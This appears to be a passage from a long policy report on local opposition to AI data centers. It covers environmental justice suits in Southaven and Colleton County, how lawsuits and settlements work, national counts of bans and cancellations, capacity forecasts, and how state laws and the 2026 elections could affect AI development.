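| Rate of resistance to proposals | 19.0% (poorest neighborhoods) | 3.8% (wealthiest) | Gadget Review |

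Holtzman's result is surprising next to the other two, since poorer people have heard less about data centers and would accept them for less money. Developers may propose more disruptive projects in poor neighborhoods, or wealthy neighborhoods may stop projects before they are publicly proposed. Either way, the figures contradict the idea that opposition comes mainly from the rich.

### Environmental justice and general local opposition

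An environmental justice objection is about who has to live with a project and who had a say in it. Unlike a general objection to having the project nearby, it would still apply if the company moved the project to another poor community without asking. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, add a third element, which they call recognition, to these questions of distribution and participation. Recognition concerns whose knowledge counts, for example whether officials treat a resident's account of her own street as evidence.

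The dispute in Colleton County, South Carolina, is a clear case of environmental justice. Developers want to build nine data centers and two substations there on woods and wetlands. Mahoney (2026) reports in *After White Town Rejected Data Center, Developers Targeted Black Area* that they came to the area after failing to build a similar campus in a mostly white county in Georgia. One organizer objected to both the choice of place and the secrecy, complaining in Canary Media's *After a white town rejected a data center* that the next move was "to fly under the radar in a rural Black community".

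Opponents in Nashville are fighting a data center next to the zoo. Axios' *Nashville data center fight taps AI fears* (2026) quotes one of them, who proposed a citywide moratorium, citing the site's closeness to "our zoo that everyone loves." That may be an excellent reason to build elsewhere, but it has nothing to do with an unequal burden. Fisk University, a historically Black institution in the same city, has its own data center plan, so a project's connection to a Black community doesn't settle whether environmental justice is a reason to support or oppose it.

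The Southaven dispute includes both an environmental justice suit and a noise suit. The NAACP is suing over pollution that falls mostly on Black residents, many of whom could not vote for the officials responsible. According to Law360, the noise suit accuses the companies of upending a suburb's "small-town charm". The same machines cause both problems, and a resident could reasonably join both cases. The noise plaintiffs deserve quiet even if they aren't poor or badly treated by officials, and nuisance law doesn't require them to be either.

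The populations near data centers differ, so whether a site's neighbors carry an unfair burden has to be checked case by case. In Boxtown, near Colossus 1, 90% of residents are Black and the median household income is $37,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* found that people within a mile of EPA-regulated data centers are disproportionately people of color but usually not disproportionately poor. Those sites are only about 10% of the country's data centers. Across the whole industry, companies mostly choose thinly populated land, and poor or minority communities do not consistently host a larger share of data centers.

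Some opposition fits neither category. In an experiment described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants on the merits of the facility, but their view of a data center depended partly on what they thought of the AI industry.

### Where blocked projects go

Lawsuits can fail to protect the worst-off if developers respond by looking for a community without a lawyer. Shintech's move upriver is the best-known precedent. The Colleton County project shows that data center developers do the same, although Mahoney does not say that a lawsuit stopped the Georgia project.

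xAI may be another example, since it acquired the Southaven site a month after the NAACP's lawyers threatened to sue in Memphis. But it also had an ordinary reason to go there, because the land is close to Colossus 2.

How much a lawsuit shifts pollution to other places depends on what it challenges. A suit over zoning or environmental review makes one site harder to use, which makes every other site more attractive. A ruling that trailer-mounted turbines need permits makes it riskier to run them without permits everywhere, including in towns that never hired a lawyer. But this deters developers only if they believe someone might sue there too, and citizen suits are concentrated in a few states.

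Payments to residents could also steer projects toward poorer counties, where companies could win support for less money. The National Security Institute estimates that giving $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, about 1% of the price of the Southaven data center. Yet a low-income family might prefer the $10,000, and lawyers who turned it down for the sake of fairness would be making that choice for them. About a fifth of non-supporters would want more than $1 million or would refuse any amount a company would pay.

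### Filing a suit and settling one

A plaintiff doesn't have to represent anyone else to enforce a permit rule. One household breathing unlawful pollution can fairly sue even if all its neighbors like the plant. Representation matters more when plaintiffs bargain, because a settlement also affects people who weren't part of the case. If the NAACP accepted a later removal date in return for a health clinic, families who had never joined would breathe the extra pollution.

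Lawyers' ethics rules leave the decision to settle to the client, but in Southaven the clients are a national organization and a state one. It would help if the organizations promised not to settle without a vote of the local members, including those on the Tennessee side.

Open membership would help as well. Anyone can join the NAACP, and members elect the officers of their branch, so residents who dislike the suit can join and argue against it. They can't do that at a small nonprofit whose board chooses its own members. Courts don't make this distinction, because an association can generally sue if just one of its members has standing.

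Settlement terms should be public before anyone signs them. Under the Clean Air Act, only the federal government gets a guaranteed chance to comment on a citizen suit settlement. If the noise case settles for a certified class, by contrast, the residents must receive notice and may object, and a judge must hold a hearing and decide whether the deal is fair. The NAACP could voluntarily give residents a similar chance to comment by publishing a draft settlement and holding meetings in Southaven and Memphis.

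Secrecy is already one of the main grievances against data centers. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort arguments from 798 Reddit posts and their comments. About 34% of the opposition arguments concerned secrecy and the way officials choose sites. Only arguments about water, power and other resources were more common. Reddit users aren't a cross-section of the public. Still, a movement that objects to nondisclosure agreements would have trouble defending its own confidential settlement.

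Openness can reduce what a company will pay, since some pay more for confidentiality. Consultation also takes time, which favors xAI while its turbines are running. But a 30-day comment period would be short compared with the six months that the NAACP's request for an injunction had already been pending by early November.

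## Whether local victories add up to influence over AI development

Any settlement in Southaven would bind one company at one site. But opponents have won delays, bans or concessions in hundreds of other places, and together those victories might slow AI development even though no single one could. So far they have only slightly reduced the computing capacity the industry is adding. Most of the opponents' demands have concerned electricity, water, noise or secrecy. The governors elected in November 2026 could make that reduction much larger, but they campaigned on the same local issues.

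### The national counts

Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centers across the United States. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The figure for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

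Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data center hate is snowballing* that the number of groups opposing data centers more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. The next count was 843. Either the movement's growth had slowed, or Data Center Watch had caught up with groups that already existed.

Counts of local bans vary even more. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, nearly all from 2026. Two months later, the law firm McGuireWoods reported only that more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Arnold & Porter cite a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that seek to ban or restrict data centers. The counts probably differ because the trackers define restrictions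 differently.

Many of these bans did not block any project, because nobody had proposed a data center in the places that adopted them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 to protect its water supply. Neither had received a specific proposal.

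### What the dollar totals include

Data Center Watch counts blocked and delayed projects together, although a delayed project may open only a few months late. Counts of cancellations alone are much smaller. The research service Heatmap Pro found that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 25 projects in 2025, up from six the year before (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). Another tracker, Sightline Climate, listed nine canceled projects in early 2026 (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

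Data centers also run late for reasons other than local opposition. Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 missed their dates. Developers wait for grid connections and permits, and The Information reports that power for the most ambitious sites is arriving far more slowly than announcements implied. If a project has local opponents and no grid connection, its delay can be attributed to the opposition even if the missing connection caused it.

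The dollar figures are the prices developers announce, and some of that money would never have been spent anyway. The investor Kevin O'Leary is backing a proposed $100 billion project in Utah, and if protesters delayed it, that project alone would add more to the total than all 45 projects from the second quarter. Requests for power are just as speculative. Developers have applied to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the Texas grid, and the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks about 311 gigawatts of that will never become real capacity, according to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese summary of its work. Developers can also apply in several counties to build a single data center, so a refusal in one county may not affect whether it gets built.

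It is often hard to tell what stopped a project. Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents protested, signed petitions and spoke at public meetings. The developer blamed construction delays caused by changes to the zoning ordinance. The protests may have influenced those changes, but Natelli did not have to say whether they had.

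Few of these projects seem to have stopped because of a lawsuit. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so its public totals don't show how many of the projects were in court. But its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, told Rogelberg in June that "we might see more of these fights escalate to a more legal front", which suggests that most had not. Court orders paused or voided approvals in places such as Imperial County, Pine Island and Prince William County, but those cases would make up a small part of a list of about 120 projects.

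### Capacity lost and capacity built

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published a project-by-project review of local data center moratoriums. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in areas with a moratorium, but SemiAnalysis expected delays for only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that developers were due to bring online in 2027.

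The moratoriums mostly did not affect the projects they targeted. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that many projects were exempt because they already had approvals, and that others would not need the affected permit until after the pause ended. The audit left out a statewide freeze in Texas, which was potentially much more serious.

| Capacity | Gigawatts | Source |
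|---|---|---|
| Projects canceled over local opposition in 2025 | 4.7 | Gizmodo |
| Projects that local moratoriums will probably delay | 2.3 | Tom's Hardware |
| Expected US additions in 2027 | 38 | Tom's Hardware |
| Expected US additions in 2028 | 62.2 | Barkin and colleagues |

SemiAnalysis sells its construction forecasts, and 10a Labs sells research to customers who want information about political risk, so neither is a neutral source. SemiAnalysis has the better method for this question because it uses satellite images to see what companies are building.

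Satellite images helped SemiAnalysis answer a claim, widespread in the spring of 2026, that developers would cancel or delay half of that year's US data center capacity. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) traced the claim to a Bloomberg article about a shortage of electrical parts in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Sightline had counted only 5 of 12 planned gigawatts as under construction, but the images showed more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the sites of just two large cloud companies. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the largest companies' own data centers by only 1%.

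SemiAnalysis expects companies to add more than 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, about as much as the world had built in total by the end of 2024. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) predict that the extra compute will make AI cheaper and smarter and speed up progress on new models. If they are right, local opposition is slightly slowing a buildout that is still accelerating.

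They also expect that chips could replace buildings and power as the main shortage in 2027 or 2028, which would further reduce the effect of local opposition. If a company has more finished data centers than chips to put in them, a county that refuses another one does not reduce how much AI the company can train. Opposition has the most effect when a company has chips but no building with the power to run them, as xAI says would be the case in Southaven without the turbines.

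A lawsuit can seriously set back one company even if it barely changes the national total. Google could lose a site in Minnesota and train its models elsewhere, but xAI has few alternative sites. Its permanent plant in Southaven will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, about 3% of what the country is due to add in 2027, yet losing it could delay the next version of Grok by months. A lawsuit is therefore more likely to affect AI development if it threatens a company that has concentrated its computing in one place.

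### Where refused projects go

The clearest example of displacement is Colleton County, South Carolina, where developers moved their project after their plans in Georgia failed. The failure delayed the AI industry while the developers found new land. Colleton County residents also oppose the project, so it may be delayed further or moved again.

Other developers stay and wait. According to Huxiu's summary, a New Mexico project by Oracle and the developer Stack ran into trouble over permits and compliance, and SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of the opening date from 2026 to 2029. Three years is a long delay in AI, but Oracle can rent space elsewhere in the meantime, so the delay does not necessarily hurt the companies that would have used the site.

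Apple's experience in Ireland is weaker evidence that projects move abroad, since the company had planned its Danish data center alongside the Irish one. American companies that move projects abroad will also face opposition there. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch now tracks campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. SemiAnalysis forecasts that roughly three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 will be in the United States, so companies are still choosing to build there.

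Federal land offers an escape from local zoning, though not from every legal challenge, as the suspended project near Boulder City, Nevada, shows.

Neighboring governments already act as if projects will move. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the nearby city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium. Such bans extend protection to people who never had to fight a developer. They also leave fewer sites available, and the remaining ones may be in the places least able to object.

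*Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that cities and their suburbs have adopted most of the bans, while two thirds of new data centers are going to rural areas. This pattern would be expected if bans were pushing data centers out of metro areas. But rural land is also cheaper, and developers had chosen many of those sites before the wave of bans in 2026. Developers can still find places to build, since the country has more than 3,000 counties and even the highest count of local restrictions covers only a small part of it.

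Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026) argues that when a town refuses a data center, the money "doesn't disappear, it relocates." Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, offers little evidence of particular moves. But according to Huxiu's summary, the largest companies have protected themselves by choosing regions with friendly governments and arranging their own power. If that is typical, the companies with the most compute are the least affected by local refusals, and most of the lost projects belong to smaller developers.

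### How local fights could reach AI itself

Local opposition could influence AI companies without a court ruling on an AI model. It could raise the companies' costs, change their promises, lead to state laws, or change who holds office.

#### Costs and training schedules

Most conditions that local and state officials want would make a data center more expensive without preventing it. A developer might have to pay for grid upgrades, study its water use or choose a different cooling system. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about these conditions than about pauses, because a developer can meet a condition and keep building. During a pause, the state refuses to issue permits, so a project that needs one cannot proceed.

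The extra cost could matter to a small developer, but it is unlikely to change what a leading AI company trains. A company that spends as much on computing as Anthropic does would probably pay a slightly higher price for more of it. No leading developer appears to have blamed a model's delay on a local refusal. The campuses that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credit with producing models such as GPT-6 include large sites in Texas, Indiana and Georgia that went ahead during the backlash.

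The residents who impose these costs are mostly trying to keep their electricity bills down and protect their water. Heatmap found that areas where electricity bills are rising are more likely to ban or restrict data centers. If higher costs slowed AI development, people who fear AI would gain something, but only as a side effect of a dispute over utility rates.

#### Disclosures and pledges

SpaceX's warning to investors about permits describes only a possible risk. A company's report that a particular council or court had made it postpone a training run would be stronger evidence of influence.

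Companies have made more concrete changes to how they deal with towns. Amazon Web Services and Google have begun to drop nondisclosure agreements, according to Barkin and colleagues. Other developers have offered credits on household electricity bills, and SpaceX has promised to supply its own power. These pledges address complaints about secrecy and utility bills but don't restrict which AI models the companies train.

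Disclosure could still help people who want to regulate AI. Legislators in New Jersey, Wisconsin and Oklahoma have proposed laws against secret data center deals, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, and a Colorado bill would require developers to estimate their water use. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute a data center holds from its electricity demand. If local fights forced companies to publish the electricity demand of each site, regulators could see where the largest training runs might take place, even though residents had asked only about strain on the grid.

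#### State law

State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on very large data centers, pausing their permits for one year. Oregon has frozen air and water-discharge permits for them until July 2027. Pennsylvania requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get the local government's consent before the state issues a permit. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centers.

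Concern about local jobs can still defeat a bill. According to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one planned for a closed paper mill. She expected that project to create more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones.

State lawmakers have mostly treated data centers as large buildings that use a lot of power and water, regardless of what the computers inside are for. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* contrasts them with Congress, where at least 13 of 43 data center bills mention AI in their titles, though only 14 of the 43 would add regulations. Local anger may have helped the federal moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez, but no state has made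 a pause depend on AI safety laws.

#### Community benefits agreements

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises residents money, jobs or other improvements in return for their support. Some local governments adopt moratoriums partly to bargain for these benefits. Saline Township's settlement with its developer was partly such an agreement. In Australia, according to a headline that Barkin and colleagues link to, AirTrunk offered a community in New South Wales A$37 million alongside plans for a A$3.7 billion data center, or 1% of the data center's price.

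An agreement could include terms that neither a judge nor a county could impose. Residents could ask a company to publish its safety tests or report how much computing it uses for training, and the company could agree. But the developer who signs is often a landlord. Ryan Companies cannot make promises about the models Google will train in Pine Island unless Google agrees. Residents would also have to give up some bargaining power over noise or money for a term that would mostly benefit people elsewhere.

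The known deals are about local benefits. Campaigners who do care about AI tend to prefer blocking projects to making deals. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide to what towns and counties can do, lists options roughly in order of power, starting with bans and moratoriums.

#### The 2026 elections

The midterm elections gave opponents their best chance yet to affect the industry as a whole. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on new data centers, according to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Developers plan 158.6 gigawatts of data center capacity in those states, 41% of the national pipeline, and more than half of that capacity is in Texas.

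This capacity is only at risk, and much of it might never have been built anyway. The winning candidates promised pauses until new rules were in place, not permanent bans. They also targeted new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts that companies are already building nationwide are less exposed. The effect would come mainly in 2028, since developers have already started about three quarters of the capacity due in the leading states in 2027.

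Texas shows how much a local backlash can move a politician and how quickly the effect can disappear. Governor Greg Abbott signed large tax breaks for data centers in 2015 and celebrated a $40 billion Google investment in November 2025. By June 2026, facing rural anger and a reelection campaign, he wanted to end the tax breaks and keep data centers out of rural neighborhoods. He paused new grid approvals in August and environmental permits on September 21. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa called the pause a "scam" and predicted that he would lift it after the election. She beat him on November 3, and the state had resumed issuing permits by November 16, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

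The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks, which some projects could absorb. Hinojosa has called for a much longer one, lasting until the legislature passes protections (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Barkin and colleagues estimated that a freeze through the 2027 session could last eight months, or nearly a year if the state waited for new rules to take effect. They assumed no break in the freeze, but developers can now try to get permits before she takes office. Republicans still control the state senate, so she will also need a deal with them to change the law.

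*Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa wants developers to use union labor, give up nondisclosure agreements and protect household bills. She complained that data centers were using up water and electricity while "the people have no say." In Ohio, the governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centers to use union labor, pay their full utility costs and bring their own energy. None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models, so the election was not a referendum on AI.

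It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. Data Center Watch wrote in September that there was "limited evidence" that positions on data centers consistently decide elections. Hinojosa won a race that few had expected to be close, but Democrats won across the country that day, so data centers may not explain her win. Politicians may still act on the issue if they believe it could lose them votes, as Abbott apparently did.

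Requiring data centers to supply their own energy, a popular condition, could worsen pollution for the people who bring environmental justice suits. The requirement helps protect other customers from higher bills, but the developer may build a gas plant next door. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and xAI already uses its own turbines in Southaven. Governors can reduce the pollution risk through the air permits their agencies issue, but voters worried about electricity bills may want different things from the law than families living beside the turbines.

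### What would show real influence

The best test over the next two years is whether the US adds less compute than forecasters expected, and whether the shortfall is in the places where people opposed data centers. SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas. If Texas pauses approvals again and falls well short, while other states build no more than planned, opposition will have reduced the national total. If Texas's projects open in Louisiana or Oklahoma instead, opposition will mostly have moved them. Researchers would need to separate both effects from those of shortages of chips and electrical parts.

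Someone also needs to track refused projects individually, starting with every refusal in a given year and recording the developer's next site, its size, its opening date and who lives nearby. This record would show how much capacity is never built anywhere, and whether refusals push data centers toward poorer communities. Matching it to court records would show whether projects facing a lawsuit are more likely to end than similar ones facing only protests. People who credit lawsuits with blocking billions of dollars of projects currently rely on totals that do not separate these two groups.

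Evidence about AI companies would have to be more specific than a risk warning. For example, a company might report that a court order had left its chips idle, or postpone a training run because a county refused a permit. Companies could also blame local opposition for a model that was late for other reasons, so independent measurements of power use at the site would help to check their claims.

Even a proven delay would show only that opponents had made AI arrive later. For the public to influence what companies build, a local or state fight would have to produce a condition on the AI itself, such as a safety test that a developer must pass before it gets power for a larger model. The Texas legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and will negotiate over data centers with a governor who has promised Texans a say. If the resulting law covers only utility bills, water and tax breaks,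 companies will still make the decisions about AI models, even after the largest political victory to come out of these local fights.
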